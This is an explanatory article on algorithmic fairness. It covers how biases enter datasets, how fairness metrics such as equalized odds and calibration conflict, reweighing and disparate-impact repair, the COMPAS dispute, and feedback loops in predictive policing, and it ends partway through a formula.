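# Algorithmic fairness as a technical problem and as a question of how data are produced

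## How a dataset comes to exist and what a fairness metric checks

Algorithmic fairness is a research field, centred in computer science, that studies whether automated decision systems treat groups of people differently and what to do about it. Such systems score borrowers, rank job applicants, flag benefit claims for investigation and estimate which patients need more care. Most use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Researchers usually study groups that anti-discrimination law protects, which are defined by characteristics such as race, sex or nationality. They call these characteristics protected attributes.

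Concern about biased computer systems predates the current wave of machine learning. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) cites a 1996 classification by Friedman and Nissenbaum that distinguishes bias rooted in social institutions, bias due to technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. Later technical research has concentrated on the data and the model, mainly using fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare a model's outputs or errors across groups. These numbers are computed from a dataset, so they depend on how that dataset was produced.

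### One loan record, from the event to the next dataset

Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021) uses the example of a loan-approval system that predicts which applicants will repay. It follows the system from data collection to deployment and names seven sources of harm that can enter along the way, one more than the first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019).

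A credit record begins when a borrower pays or misses an instalment. The events and decisions that lead to that outcome are the data-generating process, and they can differ between groups before any lender records anything. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau files to census data and found large gaps in credit scores by race, class and hometown. The gaps appear by age 25, and late payments in young adulthood account for most of them. Suresh and Guttag call it historical bias when a model causes harm even though its data describe the world accurately, so better measurement does not remove this bias.

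Next, someone has to observe what happens. The data-collection process starts here and consists of the choices about which people and facts enter the records, who records them, for what purpose and in which categories. A lender sees repayment only from applicants who got a loan, a gap researchers call selective labels. Uneven monitoring can also make equal behaviour look unequal. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a company that monitors one factory more closely than the others will count more errors there, and the higher count can then justify even closer monitoring.

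Measurement turns what the observer saw into data, and it can be less accurate for some people than for others, which Suresh and Guttag class as measurement bias. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied credit reports from a panel of 50 million US consumers. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others, on a standard measure of how well a score ranks people by risk. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the difference. Roughly half of the difference came from the content of the credit files, including how few loans or years of history they held. In their economic model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

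Labelling is a special case of measurement. The target is what the lender wants to know, here whether an applicant will repay a particular loan, and the label is the recorded value that stands in for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used credit data in which "default" meant failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days, on at least one account, within the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, 18% of people defaulted by that definition, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different outcomes. If some groups tend to fall behind on old debts while paying new ones, a model trained to predict default on any account will rank people differently from one trained to predict default on a new loan. Label bias arises when label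 errors are more common, or run in a different direction, for one group.

Then someone decides which records belong in the dataset. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for household finance, estimated in 2015 that 11.0% of adults had had no credit record in December 2010. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut that figure to 5.8%. The bureau's earlier data had omitted files that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The 2015 report had also counted files that contained only lenders' inquiries, and dropping these alone would have raised the estimate to 12.0%. Together, the corrections reclassified some 12 million people as having a credit record, with no change in their finances. For 2020 the estimate is 2.7%, or 7.0 million adults, and another 9.8% had a file too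 sparse or too old for a score. If a dataset leaves out part of the population, a model may work badly for the missing people, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Statisticians use the wider term selection bias for any distortion that arises when the people in the data differ systematically from those the model will be used on.

Training adds three more sources of harm:

- Aggregation bias occurs when developers fit a single model to groups for whom the same feature means different things.
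- Learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. Compressing a model to save memory, for instance, tends to preserve what it has learned about common cases at the expense of rare ones.
- Evaluation bias enters when the test data do not resemble the people the model will serve. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face-analysis benchmarks, so a product could fail on them and still post a good overall score.

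The lender now uses the model's score, along with a threshold, a loan officer's judgement and the bank's rules, to approve or refuse a loan. The model has become part of a sociotechnical system, which includes both the technical tool and the people, institutions and rules that produce its data and act on its output. Deployment bias, the last on Suresh and Guttag's list, is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. Their example is a tool for predicting reoffending that courts also used to help set the length of sentences.

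The decision also shapes the next dataset. An applicant who gets a loan builds a repayment history, while one who is refused still has little credit history, which makes their next application harder to assess. Blattner and Nelson suggest the term "credit score hysteresis" for the way past access to credit persists in present records.

Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions. A function *s* samples people from the population; *r* and *t* convert the features and the target into recorded proxies; *f* is the model; *k* computes the evaluation; and *h* turns the output into a decision. The notation makes it easier to see which fixes can address which problems. In their example, a medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women because the data contain too few cases, and collecting more fixes it. A colleague who predicts the suitability of job candidates from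 human ratings also adds more women to his data, but nothing improves. Collecting more data changes *s*, but his problem is in *t*, because the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. The scheme is limited as a diagnostic tool because its categories overlap, and Suresh and Guttag deliberately give no checklist of remedies, to avoid implying that a complete set exists.

### What the metrics compute

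A fairness metric comes near the end of this chain. Common metrics use at most three facts about each person: their group, their recorded label and the model's output. For yes-or-no decisions, a confusion matrix counts the people in each of the four possible combinations of output and label.

| | Label: qualified | Label: unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
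| Model rejects | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people labeled "qualified" whom the model selects. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people labeled "unqualified" whom it selects. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of selected people who are labeled "qualified".

Write G for the group, Y for the label (1 for qualified), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for selected) and S for a score, if the model produces one. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group:

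Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same observed outcome rate in each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version also requires the score to equal that rate, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 are qualified. These are three of many fairness measures. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty, most of which handle only one protected attribute at a time.

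Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy parity by approving qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it approves the same share of each group. And if the groups differ in how often they repay, parity rules out a perfect predictor. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds uses Y, the recorded label, and treats it as correct, so it always permits a perfect predictor.

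Even metrics based on the assumption that the labels are accurate can conflict. An earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that US credit scores understate group differences in late payment, so at the same score Black borrowers fall behind more often than White borrowers. The scores therefore favour Black borrowers by the standard of calibration. A different test is restricted to people with spotless repayment before and after the score date. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (2026) reports that among such people aged 25, Black consumers score on average more than 30 points below White consumers. Mathematicians have shown that this kind of conflict is general, and better data alone would not end it.

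### The same records, two possible worlds

A small example shows how much depends on the labels. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom truly qualify for a loan. The labels for group A are all correct. In group B, 100 of the 300 qualified people are labeled "unqualified", perhaps because loan officers ignored income from informal work. One model picks exactly the people who truly qualify, 300 from each group. Another reproduces the labels and picks 300 from A and 200 from B.

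| | 300/300 model, group A | 300/300 model, group B | 300/200 model, group A | 300/200 model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| *Against the records* | | | | |
| TP / FP | 300 / 0 | 200 / 100 | 300 / 0 | 200 / 0 |
| FN / TN | 0 / 700 | 0 / 700 | 0 / 700 | 0 / 800 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
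| Precision | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| *Against the truth* | | | | |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 300/300 model makes no mistakes, while the 300/200 model rejects a third of group B's qualified people. An auditor who has only the records will still prefer the 300/200 model, because it meets equalized odds exactly and has perfect precision in both groups when judged by the recorded labels. By the same labels, the 300/300 model appears to accept 100 unqualified people from group B, which is a false positive rate of 12.5% (100 of the 800 people labeled "unqualified").

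Demographic parity identifies the better model here because that model approves 30% of each group. But this works only if the groups are actually equally able to repay. If the labels are correct and only 200 people in group B can repay, the 300/300 model still satisfies demographic parity but lends to 100 people who will default, which harms both them and the lender. The same caution applies to methods that push a model towards parity, such as reweighing the training examples.

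Each person has the same group, label and output in both worlds, so any metric computed from those columns is also the same. Someone who knows how the labels were made can tell the two worlds apart. If a reviewer re-examined a random 100 of the 800 people in group B labelled "unqualified", this time counting informal income, about 12 or 13 should qualify if the labels are wrong, and none if they are right. Blattner and Nelson similarly checked whether mortgage applicants whom lenders had turned down repaid other debts, such as car loans.

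Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit that holds even when every label is correct. In one imaginary world, the best predictor of repayment adds a bonus or penalty for group membership, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In another, the best predictor is wealth, which differs between the groups and alone determines the chance of repayment. Many people would object to the first predictor and accept the second. But they chose the probabilities so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. No test that uses only those three quantities can therefore distinguish the two predictors. Seeing the features does not help either, unless one knows what they mean or how they cause one another.

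### What happens when the labels are wrong in practice

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) applied the worked example's mechanism to seven real datasets. They switched positive labels to negative for part of the disadvantaged group, trained models on the altered data and tested them on data with the original labels. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 0.08 with the unaltered data. Switching a fifth of women's positive labels raised it to 0.21, as did removing every woman from the training data. On a set of chest X-rays, switching all of women's positive labels raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.48, while removing all the women raised it to 0.06.

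On two of the seven datasets, however, one on reoffending and one on employment, even switching every positive label in the disadvantaged group produced no statistically significant change in the gap. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to proxies, features from which a model can infer the protected attribute. When proxies are weak, a model trained on the false labels cannot easily tell the groups apart, so it starts to miss qualified people in both.

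The researchers in these experiments could test against the original labels, which they treated as sound. A lender or hospital whose only labels are flawed has no such reference. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "biased ruler". In that study of image segmentation, in which a model traces the outline of an object such as an organ, flawed labels made the gap between age groups look larger than it was. Flawed labels can also make a gap look smaller than it is. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), an experiment on photographs of faces raised label corruption from 50% to 75%. The measured gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, which would have made the model seem fairer, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

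Flawed reference labels can even turn a negligible difference between groups into a finding of unfairness. *False Confidence* (2026) describes an audit of a model that outlines the bones of the neck. None of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups when the model's predictions were compared with outlines by human experts, but 11 did when the same predictions were compared with outlines by another model. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the experts. This agreement removed most of the random variation, which made a difference between age groups statistically significant even though it was too small to matter to patients.

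Researchers disagree about whether to start with precise metrics. Some argue that metrics make unequal treatment visible and give developers something definite to correct in the data, the model or the threshold. Others take the position Birhane sets out, that this approach does not change the institutions and power relations behind the records, and that researchers should study the whole sociotechnical system. Some accept parts of both views, such as Bian and You, who defend work on better metrics but also argue that mathematics without attention to its social meaning cannot solve the problem.

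## 2008 to 2018: fairness defined as a property of data and models

Early technical work on fairness looked for discrimination in records of past decisions. In *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), the computer scientists Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini framed this as a task for data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets. They wanted to detect rules in the data that put a protected group at a disadvantage, whether a person or a program had made the decisions. They expected auditors, regulators and consumer councils to use the results.

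*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of the work by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, explains the method with invented figures. A lender puts 25% of all applicants from New York City in its bad-credit class, but 75% of Black applicants from the city. Adding race to the rule that links the city to bad credit therefore triples the rate, giving a ratio of 3. The analyst sets a limit on this ratio in advance and treats any rule that reaches it as discriminatory.

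Often the records do not include race. Suppose they show only that 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood land in the bad-credit class, and census data show that 80% of its residents are Black. If applicants have the same racial mix as residents, then out of every 100 applicants, 80 are Black and only 5 are outside the bad-credit class. Even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black applicants are in that class, a rate of 94%, which is more than 3.7 times the citywide rate. Lenders who refuse a whole neighbourhood are "redlining" it. Deleting the race column does not prevent this, and the analyst needs data from outside the lender's files to detect it.

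### Reweighing the training data

Later researchers moved from finding discrimination to building models that avoid it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, began by confirming that deleting the sex column does not reliably remove discrimination. They trained a model to predict high incomes from US census data and measured the gap between the shares of men and women it selected. The gap was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 points to 17.9.

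They then tested several ways of changing the training data. One, which they called massaging, switches the labels of borderline cases. Reweighing is gentler, because it leaves every label alone and gives each training example a weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the formula with ten job applicants, five men and five women, six of whom the employer accepted.

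| Applicants | Number | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |

Before weighting, the employer had accepted 80% of the men and 40% of the women. After weighting, the acceptance rate is 60% for both. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), a comparison of fair classification methods, explains that if group and label are independent in the training data, and the model's predictions follow the labels closely, the predictions should be nearly independent of group too. Reweighing therefore aims at demographic parity, though a model that learns imperfectly may not achieve it.

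The weights depend only on the four counts in the table, so they are the same whether the employer rejected the three women wrongly or with good reason. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on accuracy "may be debatable" when a biased process produced the labels, but they scored their models against the original labels because any alternative would have required them to guess which people had the wrong label.

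By that standard, fairness required little loss of accuracy. Their best results came from a method related to reweighing that duplicates or removes borderline cases. In one test on the US census data, it cut the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. They also proved a lower bound on the accuracy lost by a model that starts out reproducing every label. With two groups of equal size and a fixed number of approvals, each percentage point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by at least half a point. Where the labels are biased, some of that measured loss is not a real loss, because accuracy is measured against those labels.

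### Similar people, repaired features and separate thresholds

Demographic parity does not govern which members of a group a model selects. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness instead, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. They wrote it as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

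Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outcomes for x, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. In a yes-or-no loan decision, if two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have between 60% and 80%. Many models meet the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance, so the company picks the one that best serves its goals. Standard optimisation software can find that model efficiently.

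The difficulty lies in choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are, because the mathematics works equally well with a bad measure and so cannot help anyone choose a good one. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to express the truth about who is similar to whom or, failing that, the best approximation that society can agree on. They thought it should be public and open to revision, and that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They called justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

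Other researchers took their standard from American law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that demanded high school diplomas and test scores, because these requirements shut out Black applicants even though they did not mention race. The ruling gave rise to the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers unintended discrimination. A legal finding depends on a description of the selection process, and companies may be unable or unwilling to disclose how an algorithm works. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed to examine the data instead of the process. They adopted the four-fifths rule, a guideline for US employment regulators, and said that a dataset has disparate impact if

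Pr(selected | minority) / Pr(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

Their test is to try to predict the protected attribute from the other features. Suppose a model breaks the rule by selecting 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority. Anyone could use its output to predict group membership, guessing "majority" for each person it selects and "minority" for everyone else. Those guesses are wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, an average error of 45%. If no predictor can get the average error down to 45%, no model with that minority selection rate can break the rule on those features.

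When a dataset fails the test, Feldman and colleagues repair its features. In their invented example, women average 550 on the SAT, a US college admission test, with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair moves both groups to a common distribution with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, and keeps everyone's rank within their own group. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Users can choose a partial repair with a setting between 0 and 1, which preserves more accuracy but leaves more of the gap between the groups. They add that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the original accuracy came from copying discriminatory decisions.

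The equalized odds method of Hardt and colleagues sets separate thresholds for each group on a finished score, without changing the data or the training. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. Full equalized odds usually needs two thresholds per group, with random decisions for people whose scores fall between them.

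Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to compare a lender's profits under different fairness criteria. They assumed that the lender makes money on any group of borrowers of whom at least 82% do not default. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces profit because the lender must judge every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since a lender that loses money through poor predictions has a reason to collect better data. But their method uses race at the moment of decision, which Kamiran and Calders had wanted to avoid because organisations can be held legally accountable for such decisions.

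Researchers, including Bian and You, sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Those that intervene during training include individual fairness and a method by Kamishima and colleagues that adds a penalty for prejudiced outcomes to the quantity a model minimises.

| Method | When it acts | What it changes | What it tries to equalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Before training | The weight of each example | Selection rates |
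| Disparate impact repair | Before training, and again on new cases | The features | Selection rates |
| Individual fairness | During training | The rules a model may learn | Treatment of similar people |
| Equalized odds | After training | The thresholds | Error rates |

This programme attracted computer scientists because it turned a moral and legal problem into optimisation, which they knew how to do. Reweighing works with ordinary learning software, the repair does not require access to a secret algorithm, and the threshold method needs only summary statistics. Several of the papers also used the same public datasets, on German credit applicants and US census incomes, so newcomers could test their ideas against earlier ones without having to get data from a bank.

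### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants had a recorded new offence within two years. Among those without one, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those with one, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

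Northpointe pointed out in reply that about the same share of the people COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended in each group. The tool therefore had equal precision across groups, which the literature on risk scores calls predictive parity. Other critics, Flores and colleagues, showed that the scores were calibrated. Some also objected that ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed 6,150 of the defendants and found support for both sides. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had equal precision for Black and white defendants at a cutoff of 4 or higher. Its error rates differed between the two groups across the range of cutoffs, including the stricter cutoff of 7 that some critics preferred.

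### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova then showed that no adjustment of COMPAS could have satisfied everyone. The argument needs only the confusion matrix. Take a group of n people and let p be its base rate, the share whose records show that they reoffended. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those people whom the tool rates low-risk, so the number of true positives is

TP = n × p × (1 − FNR)

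Since precision is TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision

The false positive rate, FPR, divides FP by the n × (1 − p) people who did not reoffend. Substituting the first two lines gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, only p / (1 − p) can differ on the right side of the equation. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the tool's high-risk ratings are never wrong or it rates nobody high-risk.

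In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. Its false positive rate must then be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. A developer can bring these two rates closer only by letting precision or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

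Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for scores that have no cutoff. They used the strict form of calibration, where each score equals the observed rate, and also wanted people who reoffend to have the same average score in each group, and likewise people who do not. Call these two averages b and a. Strict calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

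p = p × b + (1 − p) × a

Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this equation with the same a and b only if a = 0 and b = 1. These values describe a perfect score, which is 1 for everyone who will reoffend and 0 for everyone else. Any imperfect score violates at least one of the conditions unless the base rates are equal.

Both proofs are about recorded base rates. In Broward County, the records were of new arrests, which are an imperfect guide to new crimes. If two groups behave alike and only their records differ, the conflict comes from the records, but a court cannot use the proofs to determine whether the groups behave alike.

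Which metric to give up depends on the consequences for the people scored. Chouldechova analyzed a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. With the illustrative rates above and penalties of one and three years, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about four months longer on average than their white counterparts, even when precision is equal for both groups.

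The COMPAS dispute also shows that, in under a decade, the technical programme had made claims of bias precise enough to test. Reporters with no access to the algorithm could state their accusation as a pair of rates. The company could respond with a different pair, and an outside statistician could check both against the same public file and prove why they conflicted. Without that precision, the argument over whether COMPAS was "biased" might have continued indefinitely.

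### What each metric assumes about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, three of the five researchers behind the disparate impact repair, made explicit the assumptions behind such methods. They distinguished the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as test scores. Because nobody can observe the qualities directly, anyone who wants a fair decision must assume something about how the measurements relate to them. Friedler and colleagues described two common assumptions.

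The first view, "what you see is what you get," holds that the measurements closely reflect the underlying qualities, so people who look similar in the data are similar. The second, "we're all equal," holds that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so a difference between them in the data comes from how they were measured. Friedler and colleagues noted that a person can also hold the second view as a moral position, because people should not lose out over differences they did not cause.

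In the invented SAT example, if men and women are equally able and the test is skewed, moving everyone to a common scale corrects an error. If the test measures ability accurately, the same repair gives equal scores to a woman and a man whose abilities differ by 250 points. Friedler and colleagues argued that methods for individual fairness suit the assumption that measurements are accurate ("what you see is what you get"), that methods for group parity suit the assumption that the groups are equally able, and that using either kind of method under the wrong assumption can produce unfair treatment. Equalized odds and calibration make the "what you see is what you get" assumption about the label, because they treat the recorded outcome as true.

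Kamiran and Calders had already relied on the second assumption in 2011, in an example about a hospital survey. If patients in Eindhoven appear more anxious than patients elsewhere, the interviewer there may have been quicker to record anxiety. They wrote that their method assumes such differences are more likely to come from labelling than from the patients. In this example, a researcher could check by sending a second interviewer to Eindhoven.

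### Toolkits and the four-fifths rule

Until about 2018, people who wanted to use these methods usually had to adapt research code. That year IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free software library, and Microsoft researchers started another, Fairlearn. AI Fairness 360 offers dozens of metrics along with reweighing, the disparate impact repair, Kamishima's penalty and the equalized odds adjustment. Fairlearn compares a model's performance across groups and can train a model under a fairness constraint or adjust its thresholds after training.

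Software libraries such as AI Fairness 360 let users apply the same bias-mitigation methods to different kinds of data. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of these methods, the library's reweighing code works with any model that accepts weights, provided the data are in the library's own format. To put data in that format, a user specifies the label, the protected attributes and which outcome counts as favourable, but does not have to say who assigned the labels or why. The same few lines of code can then process loans, job applications or hospital records.

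The legal standard spread with the code. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traced the rule to California in 1972, where officials who wanted a 70% threshold compromised with others who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to scrutinize, and said they did not intend it as a legal definition.

In court, a plaintiff has to choose a relevant population for comparison, show a disparity with a suitable statistical test and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. Judges give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths ratio because the ratio ignores sample size. An employer that hires 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women fails the four-fifths rule, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One that hires 5,000 of 10,000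 men and 4,250 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.85, though the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Watkins and Chen found that the metric also departs from the rule it is named after. The federal guideline compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, while Feldman and colleagues compare the minority with the majority. If an employer selects 50% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants, the guideline flags a ratio of 0.6, but the metric gives 1.67 and raises no concern. Feldman and colleagues had warned that the Supreme Court resists a "rigid mathematical formula" and that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, but this warning did not always reach software users. One toolkit, Audit-AI, described the four-fifths ratio as a legal requirement. Another, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to false positive rates, a use that has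 no basis in the guideline.

By February 2022, users had downloaded AI Fairness 360 about 179,000 times and Fairlearn about 392,000 times. Watkins and Chen praised Fairlearn because it suggests no threshold and does not call its ratio "disparate impact". They also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, had taken the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

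## 2016 to 2021: evidence that arrest, rearrest and health-cost records mislead

Toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 let developers adjust a model without asking where its labels came from. Between 2016 and 2021, several groups of researchers investigated where the labels came from in police files, hospital data and the fairness field's own test datasets. They usually needed information from outside the dataset, such as a health survey or laboratory results, to find the faults.

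### Drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested how far such records depart from actual crime in Oakland, California. No city has a complete list of its crimes, so they chose drug offences, which can be estimated independently of police records. They built a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a city grid.

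By this estimate, drug use was about equally common across the city. But drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by the company PredPol. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and each day it flags the squares with the highest predicted crime rate for extra patrols. Over 2011 it mostly flagged squares that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police on extra patrols would find 20% more crime, and they added those crimes to the algorithm's data.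 Its forecasts then concentrated increasingly on the places it had already flagged.

The main fault was in whom the police recorded. Police records omit offences that officers never learned about, so a fairness metric computed from those records could not have revealed that they were missing. A forecast that kept sending officers to West Oakland could even look accurate when checked against the next day's records.

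The comparison has limits. The survey is national, so it may miss local patterns. Some people hide their drug use from interviewers, though Lum and Isaac argued that drug users have more reason to hide it from the police. The survey also measures drug use, while drug crime includes dealing. HRDAG, the human rights organisation where Lum worked, adds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the police data included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest, so calling the data "arrests" was a simplification.

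A larger limit is that no police force acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study involved no actual PredPol predictions, and the company excludes drug offences from its product because officers have so much discretion over them. Two years after the study, PredPol's founders reported from their own research in Los Angeles that the rate of arrests for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but Lum and Isaac had already pointed out that analysts often work from the same records, so both could be sending officers to the wrong places.

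### How patrols confirm themselves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this feedback mathematically. In its simplest model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Before each patrol, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour.

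Suppose crime is equally common in neighbourhoods A and B, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of patrols. The urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B because police used to patrol A more. Of the next 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to A and find 60 crimes, while 400 go to B and find 40. The totals are now 120 and 80, and after another 1,000 patrols they are about 180 and 120, still a 60/40 split. Each round of data seems to confirm the old pattern, so the department never learns that the two crime rates are equal.

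Chance can also shift the split, especially early on, and the process does not correct the shift. Ensign and colleagues showed that the final split is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

A small real difference in crime makes the problem worse. The table shows average results when officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn starts with 50 records from each.

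| Round of 1,000 patrols | Patrols to A / B | Crimes found in A / B | Total records, A / B | B's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50 / 50 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 500 / 500 | 50 / 55 | 100 / 105 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 488 / 512 | 49 / 56 | 149 / 161 | 52.0% |
| 3 | 480 / 520 | 48 / 57 | 197 / 219 | 52.6% |
| 4 | 474 / 526 | 47 / 58 | 244 / 276 | 53.1% |

B's true share of crime is 11/21, or 52.4%. B's share of the records passes that figure in the third round and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols, but this takes a very long time when the crime rates are this close and the department keeps every record. Discarding old records speeds up the shift. If the department used only the latest round, B's records would outnumber A's by a factor of 1.1 after one round and 1.21 after two, and B would get more than 90% of patrols after 24 rounds.

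The cause is that a neighbourhood gains records in proportion to its crime rate multiplied by its share of patrols. The correction cancels the second factor. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. Let a be A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each place. The chances of adding a record are then

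A: a × λ_A × (1 − a)

B: (1 − a) × λ_B × a

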